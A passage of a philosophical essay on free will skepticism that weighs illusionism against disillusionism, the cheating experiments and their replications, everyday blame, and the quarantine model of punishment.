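Thomas Nadelhoffer defends the opposite practical conclusion, called disillusionism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, disillusionists hold that if the public has mistaken beliefs about the mind and responsibility, philosophers and psychologists should help correct them, especially where those beliefs contribute to revenge, hatred and a lack of empathy. Caruso (2019), in *Free Will Skepticism and Its Implications*, likewise argues that people too often use belief in free will to justify excessive punishment and excuse inequality.

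Smilansky agrees that punishment is often needlessly cruel, particularly in the United States, but thinks people can oppose the cruelty without giving up belief in free will. He is right, since someone can believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment and still think most prison sentences are far too long. Waller replies that reform would be easier if people stopped believing in just deserts.

Letting people suffer for a belief one knows to be false is also uncomfortable. Suppose Ben stays angry with Anna for a month only because he thinks she had a power that nobody has. A philosopher who knows that nobody has it and keeps quiet is protecting morality partly by letting Anna suffer. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?*, a reply to Smilansky, warns that his view could motivate systematic deception. Smilansky admits that his position is "somewhat demeaning" but thinks telling people the truth is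 too risky.

The size of the risk is hard to judge because, as he points out, no known society has lived without holding people responsible. The encyclopedia compares his fears with older fears about religion. People predicted that morals would collapse if belief in God declined, and societies have since grown more secular without collapsing. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster. But people who lost their faith generally went on believing in moral responsibility, so their example doesn't show that people can manage without that belief too.

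*Free Will and Retribution Today* (De Caro and Marraffa, 2014) offers a closer comparison with the early Lutherans and Calvinists. They believed that God had settled everything and that human beings had no free will, yet their communities did not collapse. Max Weber argued that belief in predestination even gave the Calvinists extraordinary energy for worldly work. Smilansky doubts that these believers gave up on responsibility, since they lived by strict codes and held each other to them. He is probably right, but his answer weakens his own case, because if a community can deny free will in church and still hold its members to account, hearing the truth may do less harm than he fears.

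Illusionism also depends on ordinary people thinking that responsibility requires libertarian free will. De Caro and Marraffa describe mixed evidence for this. Nahmias and colleagues told students about a supercomputer that works out from the laws of nature, twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. Of these students, 76 percent thought Jeremy robbed it of his own free will and 83 percent thought he was to blame. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked more abstractly whether anyone could be fully morally responsible in a universe where earlier events completely cause everything, and 86 percent said no. But when they asked other participants about a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, 72 percent held him fully responsible.

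Nichols and Knobe suspect that strong emotion distorts the answers about the murderer. Even if it does, the answers suggest that people who stop believing in free will in the abstract would still blame actual wrongdoers. If so, losing the belief would probably threaten social order less than Smilansky fears and reduce vengeance less than Nadelhoffer hopes.

### The cheating experiments

If Smilansky is right about excuses, people who stop believing in free will should behave worse. *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) seemed to show that they do. In the first experiment, 30 students read a passage by the scientist Francis Crick. Some read that free will is an illusion, and the others read about consciousness in a passage that didn't mention free will. They then did twenty sums in their heads. The experimenter told them that because of a fault, the computer would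 show each answer unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had pressed it. Students who had read the attack on free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, and the others fewer than 10 times.

In this experiment, a student who did nothing counted as a cheat, so the passage may have made people passive instead of dishonest. Vohs and Schooler ran a second experiment, with 122 students, in which cheating took some effort. One group spent fifteen minutes thinking about statements such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers", while others read statements in favour of free will or facts about sugar cane. All of them then worked on fifteen test questions for a dollar per correct answer. The experimenter pretended to have a meeting and left them to mark their own work, shred it and take their pay from an envelope of coins. On average, the group that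 had read the deterministic statements took more money than any other group, and more than students earned when the experimenter marked their work.

Because the students shredded their answers, Vohs and Schooler knew only the total each group had taken, and one or two greedy people in a group could have accounted for the difference. The result also looks weaker in a version of the paper with corrected statistics. The overall comparison of the five groups narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of .05 (p = .068), though the comparison between the deterministic group and the rest is still significant (p = .01). Vohs and Schooler warned that deterministic messages might encourage cheating, but asked readers not to overinterpret a study of minor dishonesty.

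Other researchers have had trouble getting the same result. *Many Labs 5*, a later replication project, reports that Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla (2015) found no effect on cheating when they gave people arguments against free will. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues then ran five online studies with 2,499 people for *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020). Nadelhoffer defends disillusionism, so he had a stake in the outcome, but he and his colleagues registered their plans for four of the studies in advance and made all their data public.

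In three of these studies, participants answered fifteen test questions on paper, saw the correct answers and reported their own scores, with a ten-dollar bonus for the ten best. Crick's passage had no detectable effect on either their belief in free will or the scores they claimed. In the largest study, with 982 people, the deterministic statements weakened belief in free will slightly. Those who read them claimed an average of 9.88 correct answers, compared with 10.11 for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction from the one Vohs and Schooler reported.

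The temptation may have been weaker than in the original experiment, because these participants had only a small chance of a bonus, while the students could walk out with the coins. A more important limitation is that the statements hardly changed anyone's mind. They lowered belief in free will on the main questionnaire by about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. An experiment like this can't show how people would behave if they really lost the belief. Critics also object that the passages in such studies don't represent what most skeptics think. For example, a passage telling readers that they are biological computers doesn't include Pereboom's reasons for continuing to hold people answerable.

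Crone and Levy (2018), in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, avoided these problems by measuring beliefs that people already had. In four studies, a total of 921 people in the United States answered questions about free will and decided how to divide money between themselves and a charity. In three of the studies, they also rolled a die in private and reported the number, knowing which numbers paid best. Crone and Levy could not tell whether any individual had lied, but they could check whether people who doubted free will reported the best-paying numbers more often than chance would predict.

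The correlations of belief in free will with cheating (−0.03) and generosity (−0.06) were not distinguishable from zero. A single roll of a die is a crude test, but it did detect other differences. People who said that being moral was central to who they were cheated less (−0.16) and gave more (0.17). Belief in a non-physical soul also went with slightly less cheating, though not with more generosity. A meta-analysis of almost 150 studies by Oliver Genschow and colleagues, which Nautilus described as a preprint, is consistent with the free will results.

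### What is left of the case for illusion

The original cheating result now looks unreliable, and there is little evidence that people who doubt free will behave worse than anyone else. Smilansky can still defend his argument about excuses, because nobody could have caught the people who lied about a die roll, so they needed no excuse. Crone and Levy accept that belief in free will might matter more where people expect to have to justify themselves, as Anna did, knowing that Ben would ask why she hadn't come.

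Smilansky can also point out that the people in these experiments presumably grew up among parents and teachers who blamed them when they did wrong. He predicts that children who never learned to think of blame as deserved would become less dependable adults, and no study of today's adults can rule that out. This is a reason to change slowly but a weak reason to say nothing, since keeping the belief is also a risk. The belief harms those whom others punish too harshly because of it.

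The loss of credit and meaning doesn't depend on the cheating experiments. If the devoted mother deserves no credit, that is sad even if everyone goes on behaving well. It doesn't follow that anyone should keep the truth from her or her children. They might prefer to know it, and her children might go on admiring her just as much.

It may already be too late to keep quiet about free will. Smilansky himself notes that well-known scientists tell the public it doesn't exist, and that more popular books deny it than ever before. Ben has already begun to wonder whether Anna could have helped what she did, and he can't choose to forget the question. The compatibilist half of Smilansky's view is more useful to him. He can treat Anna as a responsible adult, because she had the self-control that a small child lacks, while remembering that this is not entirely fair to her.

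## How much everyday blame would change

Suppose Ben becomes convinced that causes from before Anna's birth settled her choice, and that she doesn't deserve to suffer for it. He still has to decide whether to ring her, what to say and whether to ask her for a lift again. Several arguments suggest he would do roughly what he would have done anyway. Skeptics use some of them to reassure people that ordinary life would continue, and critics use others to argue that skepticism makes no practical difference.

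### What criticism and apology are for

Much of what people do when they blame each other is useful whether or not anyone deserves blame. Ben criticises Anna to make her understand what it meant to him to miss an appointment he had waited four months for. He asks for an apology partly to find out whether she cares, and he stops relying on her because he doesn't want to miss another appointment. Pereboom gives these as the aims of holding people answerable, and near-determinism doesn't threaten any of them.

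Anna can still apologise, though apology looks harder to keep because people usually apologise by admitting that they are to blame. She can say that she remembered the promise, that she went to the lake because she wanted to, and that she is sorry and won't do it again. None of this implies that she deserves to suffer. She can also offer what Bruce Waller calls take-charge responsibility, which people have when they undertake to see something through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who agrees to organise a conference, which is then ruined by a snowstorm or her own laziness. Whether she deserves blame is a separate question from whether she took charge. Anna took charge of getting Ben to the hospital, and she can now take charge of getting him a new date and driving him there. Ben might value that more than hearing how terrible she feels.

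Peter van Inwagen doubts that skeptics about moral responsibility can consistently even criticize people. The encyclopedia quotes his story about a philosopher who had written a paper denying that anyone is morally responsible. When someone stole his books, he said, "That was a shoddy thing to do!" Van Inwagen thinks nobody can consistently say this and also deny that the thief was morally responsible. The remark was inconsistent with the paper if the philosopher meant that the thief deserved to suffer for it, but not if he meant only that the thief had treated him badly.

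So the argument from usefulness works for most quarrels, but it also limits how long they should last. Suppose that before Ben rings, Anna has realised what she did, been horrified by it and changed her ways. Someone who believes in desert can say that she still deserves a telling-off. On the forward-looking view, Ben may want an apology for the sake of the friendship, but after that his anger serves no further purpose. Anger at the dead is similar, since a man who is still furious with a father who died ten years ago can't reform him, make up with him or protect himself against him.

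### What is true of everyone

Near-determinism, if true, applies to Anna, her even-tempered colleague Clare and the neighbour who drives Ben to his next appointment, so it gives Ben no reason to treat any of them differently from the others. It also leaves ordinary excuses unchanged. Whatever Ben thinks about free will, he still needs to know whether Anna missed the appointment because of a truck or because she spent the day at the lake, since a friend who missed it only because of a truck will probably come next time.

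Skeptics and people who believe in desert would accept nearly all the same excuses, but for slightly different reasons. Someone who believes in desert would excuse Anna because the truck shows that she doesn't deserve blame, while a skeptic, who thinks nobody deserves blame, would excuse her because it shows that there is nothing in her conduct to protest against or change.

But a fact that is true of everyone can still be a reason to change how we treat everyone. Suppose a shop's scales add a kilo to every parcel. The heaviest parcel is still the heaviest, but every customer pays too much. Similarly, if people blame each other partly for failing to use a power that nobody has, they blame everyone too much. They could blame everyone less and still think Anna behaved worse than a friend who was ten minutes late.

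### The thief and the judge

In an ancient story, Zeno, the founder of Stoic philosophy, was beating a slave for stealing when the slave protested that he had been fated to steal. Zeno replied that he had been fated to be beaten too. In the modern version, a thief tells a judge that determinism left him no choice but to steal, and the judge answers that he has no choice about the sentence either.

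Uschanov (2001), in *Determinism, Self-Reference and Morality*, treats the joke as a serious argument. Holding someone responsible is itself an action, so if determinism excuses the theft, it also excuses the conviction, and the two excuses cancel out. The judge can cite his comfortable childhood as an excuse for convicting, just as the thief can cite his appalling childhood as an excuse for stealing. Uschanov mentions the British prosecutor and judge Christmas Humphreys, who seems to have thought this way. Humphreys was a Buddhist who believed that karma had made him a prosecutor just as it had led criminals to commit crimes.

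Uschanov also gives a more domestic example. Charles has persuaded Diana that determinism is true. He then sees her tell off a neighbour's teenage son for bouncing a basketball outside her window during her nap. Charles objects that she has no right to do that, because nobody acts freely. Diana answers that she then isn't free to choose whether to tell the boy off. If Charles insists that she is, he has given up determinism. If he says that he can't help criticising her, he has to allow her the same defence.

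This is a good reply to anyone who applies determinism only to the people he wants to excuse. The thief can't deny that he deserves blame for stealing and still say that the judge deserves blame for sentencing him. Likewise, Charles can't say that Diana deserves blame for scolding.

However, even if Diana doesn't deserve blame for telling the boy off, because nobody deserves blame for anything, she may still have been wrong to do it. The judge's answer likewise doesn't justify his sentence, since the sentence and the theft both had causes and having a cause justifies neither. Suppose Diana scolded the boy because she thought he deserved to feel bad. If nobody deserves that, her belief is false whatever made her hold it, just as a faulty calculator's answer is wrong even though the calculator could not have given another. Charles can tell her this and recommend that she stop, without blaming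 her.

Uschanov would object that determinism leaves no room for such recommendations. He criticises Susan Wolf for claiming that determinism gives people no reason to choose one attitude over another, and Paul Russell for asking whether they have reason to give some attitudes up. In his view, neither explains how determinism could give anyone a reason to choose an attitude, as opposed to causing her to have it. But understanding a reason can be one of the causes of what a person does. Charles's remark may cause Diana to think again about the boy, and she may then leave him alone because she finds the argument convincing. All of this is compatible with determinism. Uschanov would be right only if fatalism were true and thinking made no difference to what people do.

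### Quick anger and slow anger

Shaun Nichols distinguishes immediate reactions, which he calls narrow-profile responses, from reflective ones, which he calls wide-profile responses. Ben's fury that morning, when he realised that Anna wasn't coming, was a narrow-profile response, and he probably felt it before he had thought about the causes of anything. If he decides a week later to leave her out of his birthday party, that is a wide-profile response, because he has had time to think. A theory about free will can hardly prevent the fury, but it might change his mind about the party.

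In *After incompatibilism* (2007), Nichols recalls that since college he had thought libertarianism delusional and compatibilism in bad faith, so he sided with those who say that no one is truly responsible. After two decades of calling himself a nihilist, he noticed that he still treated his friends as before. The experiments by Nichols and Knobe suggest that ordinary people are similar, since abstract doubts about responsibility largely disappeared when the question was about a particular murderer.

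Skeptics can accept the first flash of anger, as Caruso does, and ask people only not to act on it later. That is a modest request, but it could make a large difference. Ben can't do much harm in the few minutes after he realises Anna isn't coming. He could do far more over the following month by sending her cruel messages or turning their friends against her, and he would have plenty of time to think before doing either.

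The line between the two kinds of anger is not sharp, though. Three weeks later Ben might see a photograph of the lake and be furious again before he can stop himself. A grudge may consist partly of many such moments, in which case reflection will shorten it less than skeptics hope. Strawson's claim that people can't escape resentment is most convincing about these moments and much less so about whether Ben then writes to Anna.

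### How much skeptics and compatibilists agree

If skeptics and compatibilists would give Ben the same advice, he may not need to know which of them is right. The compatibilist Sean Carroll thought his differences with Caruso were mostly verbal, though he had expected a wider gap before they talked at length. When he introduced their interview on 28 September 2026, Carroll noted that Caruso doesn't deny that people make choices and isn't against enforcing the law.

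Caruso has a similar amount in common with the compatibilist Daniel Dennett, with whom he wrote the book-length debate *Just Deserts* (2021). Robert H. Wallace, reviewing the book in *Daniel C. Dennett and Gregg D. Caruso, Just Deserts*, remarks that they agree on so much that it is sometimes hard to tell what they are debating. Both reject libertarian free will, and neither thinks basic desert is worth keeping as a justification for what people actually do. Dennett still says that wrongdoers deserve penalties, but he means that they knowingly broke rules that are good for everyone to have. He suggests that asking whether they truly deserve the penalties is as confused as asking whether money has true economic value.

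Wallace has a good answer to the comparison with money. He imagines explaining how useful currency is to someone from *Star Trek*, where Earth has a successful economy without it. Money is useful only where people depend on it, and they might come to depend on something else. If blame is a tool in the same sense, a different way of dealing with wrongdoers might work better, even though blame is useful today.

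The agreement also has limits. Dennett is an unusual compatibilist because he doesn't rely on basic desert. Kelly McCormick accepts it and defends angry blame, so she and Pereboom would give Ben different advice. Even Dennett and Caruso, who would handle a broken promise in the same way, disagree strongly about punishment for crimes such as burglary.

### What would lose its warrant

The case for a large change begins with the parts of blame that serve none of these purposes, above all the urge to strike back. Caruso notes that people feel this urge even towards a driver who cuts them off in traffic. Suppose Ben hears that it rained all day at the lake, and that Anna's car broke down on the way home and she spent the night at the side of the road. He may well be pleased. His pleasure makes some sense if she deserved to suffer. But if no one deserves to suffer, his friend just had a miserable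 night that taught her nothing about keeping promises.

Honderich and Clark would join the skeptics in asking people to give up grudges and hatred too, as far as these rest on the idea that the wrongdoer made herself what she is. Someone with a grudge holds on to a complaint after the wrongdoer has apologised and changed her behaviour, when the complaint no longer serves a purpose. Hatred goes further, because it involves wanting someone's life to go badly.

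The change would reach well beyond quarrels. Someone who no longer thought that the rich deserve their wealth and the poor their poverty might feel less entitled to his salary and less contemptuous of a man who sleeps in a doorway. The Stanford neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky goes further. According to Weiler's summary in *How to live in a world without free will*, he thinks people should stop judging one another, and themselves, for behaviour they can't control. If this covers all behaviour, it would be an enormous change, since people judge each other all day long. But Ben has to judge whether Anna is reliable to decide whether to trust her, so the advice is sensible only if it means that he should stop condemning her.

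Skepticism would require a fairly small change in how people think they should behave. Parents already tell their children not to gloat or hold grudges, and a compatibilist can give the same advice. The change in how people actually behave when they are angry would be large, and they would lose a common defence of that behaviour. Ben, for example, could no longer justify his pleasure at the breakdown by saying that Anna deserved it.

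### Promises, consent and paternalism

The philosopher D. Justin Coates argues that if the skeptics are right, we would lose much more than grudges, because we couldn't make sense of how promises bind people, why consent matters or what is wrong with paternalism (overriding an adult's choices for her own good). In each case, what a person says or decides changes what other people may do. By promising Ben a lift, Anna gave him a claim to it that he did not have before. By signing a consent form, Ben allows a surgeon to operate on him. And if Anna accepts a job that Ben is sure will make her unhappy, he may argue with her, but he may not ring her employer and turn it down on her behalf.

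The example of Professor Plum helps explain why any of this would depend on free will. Suppose the neuroscientists press their button and Plum agrees to sell them his house. Most people would say he has not validly consented. If Plum's four cases are as alike for consent as Pereboom thinks they are for blame, nobody has ever validly consented to anything.

A skeptic can answer that consent has a different purpose from blame. It protects people from being used by others. The scientists are using Plum to get his house, which is the kind of use consent is supposed to prevent, but an ordinary upbringing has no such aim. A small child can't consent to surgery because she doesn't understand it, but Ben does, and he has an interest in deciding what happens to his body, whatever caused his decision. Adults also usually know their own lives better than people who would make decisions for them, which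 is a reason against paternalism even if no choice is free. These answers seem good enough to save consent and the limits on paternalism.

Promises are harder for Pereboom to preserve, because he concedes that if determinism rules out alternatives, it also rules out obligations. A promise that creates no obligation is little more than a prediction of what one will do, so Ben could complain only that Anna predicted her own behavior badly.

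Waller avoids this problem by arguing that people can be obliged to do things they are unable to do. The encyclopedia cites several sets of experiments that support him, including one by Buckwalter and Turri (2015). Ordinary people in these experiments judged that someone had a moral obligation whether or not she was able to fulfil it, but her ability strongly affected whether they blamed her. A skeptic needs this combination to say that Anna could have owed Ben the lift even if she was unable to choose it, and still not deserve blame for failing to come. The experiments can't prove that most people are right about this, but they show that separating obligation from blame is consistent with common sense.

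### The broken promise under four views

The table describes what would happen if Ben held each of the four views about Anna. In the last row he has the ordinary belief in free will, since Smilansky wants most people to keep it.

| View | What Ben believes | What he feels | What he says to Anna | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one deserves blame (Pereboom, Caruso) | She knowingly let him down but doesn't deserve to suffer for it | Hurt and disappointment, after a flash of anger that he tries not to feed | He asks why she went and tells her that he needs friends he can count on | Asks for an apology, and relies on her again once she has changed |
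| Blame is justified even if causes settle our choices (Strawson, Hieronymi) | She disregarded him, and the causes of her choice don't alter that | Resentment | She knew what the appointment meant to him and went anyway | Asks for an apology, and keeps his distance until she shows him more regard |
| Blame should soften (Honderich, Clark) | She acted on her own wishes but did not originate them | Milder resentment, with no wish to see her suffer | She let him down, and he can see how she came to treat promises lightly | Asks for an apology, and looks for ways to make the next promise easier to keep |
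| Belief in free will should be left alone (Smilansky) | She could have chosen otherwise, in a sense that Smilansky thinks is false | Resentment, and a feeling that she has earned it | She had a choice and made the wrong one | Asks for an apology, and may stay cold for a while because she deserves it |

The last column varies least, so a neighbour who saw only what Ben did might not guess which view he held. Anna would be more likely to notice, because most people can tell whether a friend is disappointed in them or wants them to suffer. They may also find it easier to apologise to a disappointed friend.

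Which view Ben holds matters less for what he says in the first conversation than for when he thinks the matter is over. Suppose that Anna has apologised, driven Ben to his new appointment and kept every promise for a year. The skeptic's aims have all been met. On Hieronymi's account, Ben's resentment was a response to Anna's disregard, and she now shows him plenty of regard. If Ben follows Honderich, he gave up wanting her to suffer long ago. He could still feel that she hasn't suffered enough only if he thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, as some compatibilists do.

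### What would settle the matter

Part of the dispute is about what people want when they blame someone. An experiment could ask angry people to choose between two outcomes. In one, the person who wronged them understands what she did and never does it again, but nothing bad happens to her. In the other, she has a terrible month and learns nothing. People who would be satisfied with the first outcome could give up the idea of desert and lose very little. Researchers would have to ask them while they were still angry, because most people sound more reasonable once they have calmed down.

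According to the encyclopedia, the long-term effects of losing belief in free will are an open question, and short experiments like those on cheating can't answer it. Researchers could instead follow people who come to doubt free will on their own, and ask their friends and relatives over several years whether quarrels with them have become shorter or less bitter. Nichols's experience suggests that the friends might notice nothing, but that is only one man's description of himself.

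Neither study would answer Coates, because people might go on relying on promises and consent even if they had no good reason to. Skeptics would still need to explain how a person can bind herself by a promise when causes she didn't control settled both that she made it and whether she would keep it. Compatibilists think they can explain this by pointing to Anna's ability to understand reasons and act on them. If skeptics borrow that explanation, they will again have to say why the same ability isn't enough for her to deserve blame.

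## How much punishment would change

The most Ben can do to Anna is end the friendship, but a state can lock a person up for decades. Whether anyone deserves to suffer therefore matters much more in a criminal court than in a quarrel. Ben can criticise Anna and ask for an apology without believing she deserves to suffer. A ten-year prison sentence needs a stronger justification, which for many people rests largely on the offender deserving it.

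### What falls if basic desert falls

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to their wrong, whether or not it does any further good. Walen (2014), in *Retributive Justice*, divides it into three principles. The first is that people who culpably commit serious crimes morally deserve proportionate punishment. The second is that it is right, or good in itself, for a legitimate punisher to give it to them. The third is that nobody may punish people who don't deserve it, or punish wrongdoers out of proportion to what they did.

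If no one deserves to suffer in the basic sense, the claim about what criminals deserve is false, and the claim that it is good to give them what they deserve has nothing to apply to. But the ban on undeserved punishment could still hold. As Smilansky noticed, it would then protect everybody, so a skeptic who kept it could never punish anyone. Skeptics who want courts and prisons must therefore either relax the ban or show that their proposed treatment of offenders isn't punishment. Walen takes punishment to be a burden that someone deliberately places on a wrongdoer for the wrong.

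Walen illustrates the appeal of retributivism with a judge who has to sentence a rapist. An illness has left the man unable to commit another violent crime, and he has enough money to live on. The judge could send him to a tropical island of his choice if he regularly poses for videos in prison clothes so that the public thinks he is suffering. Nobody would ever find out. This sentence would deter others as effectively as prison, yet many people think it would be unjust.

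Skeptics suspect that this reaction comes from a desire for revenge. Shaun Nichols replies that most of morality has emotional roots, including the rule that we should help strangers, which nobody wants to give up. He is right that an emotional origin doesn't by itself discredit a rule. But even Nichols thinks the retributive rule is too weak to justify prison, because it competes with the rule against harming people. The retributive rule might justify a small penalty for someone who cheats at a game.

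Caruso (2023) argues in *Rejecting Retributivism* that courts should stop relying on desert even if the arguments against free will are inconclusive. Legal punishment harms people on purpose, so it needs a very secure justification. Retributivists assume that offenders have the kind of free will that desert requires, but every account of it faces serious unanswered objections. In *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons*, Caruso (2023) compares this demand for a secure justification with the rule that a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. His critic Raff Donelson wonders whether letting the guilty go unpunished might also be a wrong, and therefore a risk as well. Caruso answers that most retributivists today think desert permits punishment but does not require it.

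The argument is strong against prison time whose only purpose is to give an offender what he deserves. But any justification that replaces desert, including a prediction that someone will offend again, must meet the same high standard.

### Moral education, deterrence and self-defence

Parents often punish children to teach them right from wrong, and the state might punish criminals for the same reason. Pereboom and Caruso doubt this would work, since most adult criminals already know their society's moral code and are harder to change than children.

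Deterrence is a more common justification. Jeremy Bentham thought that the state should punish people when, and only when, this produces the most happiness overall, mainly by making everyone else safer. Pereboom and Caruso object that his theory could call for punishments that are far too harsh, or for framing an innocent person when the police can't solve a series of horrible crimes. Even when the prisoner is guilty, the state harms him without his consent to benefit others, which seems to use him as a mere tool. Dana Nelkin suggests that desert can answer this last objection, because a man who deserves prison has less reason to complain if his sentence also deters others. Skeptics can't give this answer, because they deny that anyone deserves punishment.

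Daniel Farrell starts instead from the right of self-defence. People may harm an attacker as much as they must to stop him, and they may threaten him with that harm beforehand. Farrell argues that the state, acting on everyone's behalf, may make such threats and carry them out. Pereboom (2021), in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, replies with the example of a householder who faces an intruder intent on killing her. She may knock him out to stop him. But if he trips and she ties him up, she may not then hit him, even if she had threatened to and he attacked anyway. A convicted criminal is already in custody, like the tied-up intruder. Self-defence allows the state to keep him away from people he might hurt, but not to make him suffer.

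### The quarantine model

Pereboom and Caruso conclude that the state should treat dangerous offenders roughly as it treats people with dangerous infections. Caruso, in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. Criminals are not morally responsible for their crimes in the basic desert sense.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible, in this or any other sense, for having caught them.
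3. It is sometimes permissible to quarantine these carriers anyway, because people have a right to protect themselves and others from harm.
4. For similar reasons, it could be just as legitimate to detain a dangerous criminal, even if he doesn't deserve it.

A compatibilist will reject the first step but could accept the conclusion, since people may also defend themselves against attackers who are responsible for their actions. The steps about disease are hard to deny. In Pereboom's example, doctors may isolate a child who caught a deadly virus before birth, although she has done nothing wrong. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a dangerous criminal is enough like her.

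Under what Caruso calls the principle of least infringement, the state may not treat a dangerous offender worse than safety requires. Just as nobody quarantines people for a common cold, Pereboom and Caruso would not lock up a repeat shoplifter, though they might monitor or fine him. Even a killer who can never safely be released should have as decent a life as security allows.

The state would also have a duty to rehabilitate the people it detains. A prisoner doesn't deserve to lose his liberty, and other people benefit from his detention, so in fairness they should pay for reasonable efforts to make him safe to release, just as they should pay to treat a quarantined patient. Caruso adds that governments should try to prevent crime by reducing poverty, homelessness, abuse and untreated mental illness, just as a good health service tries to prevent epidemics.

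Michael Corrado, who also rejects basic desert, objects that Pereboom and Caruso treat every criminal as if he were ill. They answer that rehabilitation should appeal to an offender's reason wherever possible, and they cite a programme that Vermont started in 1988. Prisoners met in groups three to five times a week. At each meeting one man described something he had done and what he had thought before, during and after it, and the others helped him find the excuses he had made to himself. Of 28 men who took part, half later faced a new criminal charge, compared with 71 percent of 96 who did not. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small, and the men who took part may have been more ready to change.

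### Detention before a crime and without an end date

Doctors can quarantine a person who hasn't infected anyone yet. By analogy, the state could apparently detain someone who hasn't committed a crime. Caruso opposes this in nearly all cases, and Kelly McCormick asks how he can justify that. He can't object that such people don't deserve detention, because he thinks convicted murderers don't deserve it either.

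Caruso can still tell the innocent from the guilty by what they have done, but that doesn't protect someone who may commit a crime next year. He therefore adds other reasons against detaining people because of predicted crimes: predictions of violence are often wrong, and governments would misuse the power. He compares the causes of a violent act to a combination lock with twenty dials, which stays shut if even one is out of place. He therefore thinks people who haven't offended are entitled to a presumption of harmlessness.

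Caruso allows for rare exceptions. Suppose someone has secretly given a man a drug that makes it virtually certain he will murder somebody within a week. There is no antidote, and the man is too strong for monitoring to be enough. Caruso might detain him for the week, and says all the retributivists he has asked would do the same.

Pereboom would go further and let the state detain even a rational person who has shown an intention to do serious harm. In a case that came before the Supreme Court of California, Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist that he wanted to kill a young woman, Tanya Tarasoff. The therapist tried to have him detained, but a supervisor overruled this, and Poddar killed her. Caruso points out that people who seem this dangerous have often broken a law already, for example by stalking someone.

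Most of these replies depend on predictions being poor, so they would weaken if brain scans became reliable. One of Caruso's reasons would still hold. The drugged man can't respond to reasons, but most people who are thinking about a crime still can, and the state should leave them the chance to change their minds.

Errors of prediction also matter after a conviction. Under retributivism, an offender can't serve more than his crime warrants, however dangerous he seems, which at least protects him from the mistakes of the people who assess him. Pereboom and Caruso would detain mass murderers and serial rapists for as long as they remain a threat, which may be for life. *Pushing The Boundaries of The Quarantine Model* also raises the difficulty of reliably identifying dangerous people. Pereboom and Caruso could restore some protection by making the state prove again every year or two that a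 prisoner is still dangerous, but he would still have no guaranteed release date.

### Grave offenders who are no longer dangerous

Other offenders might be punished too lightly. Suppose a man murders his rich uncle for an inheritance and has no other relatives whose deaths would enrich him. After the murder, self-defence seems to justify little or no punishment.

Saul Smilansky makes a related objection in *Pereboom on Punishment*. He thinks that if prisoners don't deserve to lose their liberty, the state owes them generous compensation, so prisons would have to become delightful. He calls this "funishment", and argues that it would deter so few people that the policy would defeat itself. Pereboom answers that prisoners are owed decent conditions and help returning to society, not a five-star hotel. He adds that Norway, whose prisons are about as comfortable as a two-star hotel, has much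 less crime than the United States. This makes Smilansky's prediction doubtful, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

In the nephew's case, Pereboom relies on what he calls the general deterrence prerogative. If self-defence justifies some penalty for an offender, the state may make it somewhat heavier when this deters many more people or makes deterrence much cheaper. The heavier penalty must still leave the offender able to live a reasonably good life. Pereboom has in mind fines and prison terms of a few months. He thinks a credible threat of losing the money would deter greedy relatives.

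This brings back the objection about using people. Pereboom accepts that the state uses the nephew, but denies that it uses him merely as a means if it also protects his chance to flourish. He also argues that offenders owe compensation. If Alice and Bob tear down a garden fence, it is fair to make them, rather than two innocent bystanders, rebuild it, whether or not they deserve the work. Criminals make a costly justice system necessary, so they can bear some of its cost. *Deterrence and Self-Defence* raises a further doubt, because harming people in self-defence is supposed to be a last resort, and governments have many fairly harmless ways to stop people turning to crime.

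Caruso and Pereboom disagree about how much deterrence is necessary. Caruso thinks it is enough that publicly detaining dangerous people deters others as a side effect. Pereboom doubts that this is enough for financial fraud, because rich and well-educated people will calculate that fraud is worth the risk if they can lose only a trading licence. He seems right about fraud, but his solution gives up the claim that the state would no longer punish anyone, because a fine imposed on a harmless person to deter others is a deliberate burden for a wrong.

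McCormick asks what victims would think. In her example, a student called Brock drugs and sexually assaults Aaliyah, spends a year in a comfortable prison and then returns to their small college, where she can't avoid him. Caruso says he would keep Brock in prison longer if Brock was still dangerous, and could ban him from the college in any case. This protects Aaliyah, but she may still feel that a year is too little for what Brock did. Caruso replies that she has no right to a punishment that nobody could justify, which is true if he is right about desert, though it will probably not comfort her much.

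### Red cards and fair rules

In the Tufts Now interview *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?*, given with Caruso about their book, Daniel Dennett defended his non-basic kind of desert by comparing punishments to yellow and red cards in football. A player can't get out of a red card by describing his childhood. If he chooses to play, he holds himself responsible, and if he gets the card, he deserves it. Dennett wanted plenty of mercy and pardons, but he said, "The law that has no punishment is just a suggestion." He said even a quarantine works only if the state can punish people who break it.

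Caruso answered with the argument from luck and praised South Africa for acknowledging the wrongs of apartheid without seeking retribution. Dennett argued that the example supported his own view, because pardoning someone implies that they were responsible.

Pereboom is willing to say that the footballer deserves his penalty, since this kind of desert depends on what makes the game work and so isn't basic. But he and Dennett disagree about more than a word, because a system of fixed rules differs from quarantine in practice. A referee can't send off a player for looking likely to foul someone, or keep him out of the game for life because he still looks aggressive. The referee does send off a player who has committed a serious foul, even if he plainly won't do it again. Under Dennett's rules, people would know the penalty for each crime in advance, and an offender who had served his sentence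 could go home. Pereboom wants rules of this kind for insider trading but not for violent crime.

None of these differences depends on desert. A skeptic could favour fixed penalties because they let people plan their lives and limit what officials can do to them, and would then pass the same sentences as Dennett.

The comparison with football also makes criminal law look fairer than it is. Footballers choose to play, start on equal terms and lose little when they get a red card. People don't choose to be born under a criminal code, and a burglar who grew up with violence and hunger did not have the same start in life as the judge. If penalties are fair only when people have had a reasonable chance to obey the rules, Dennett had much the same reason as Caruso to punish this burglar less harshly.

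### One crime and five sentences

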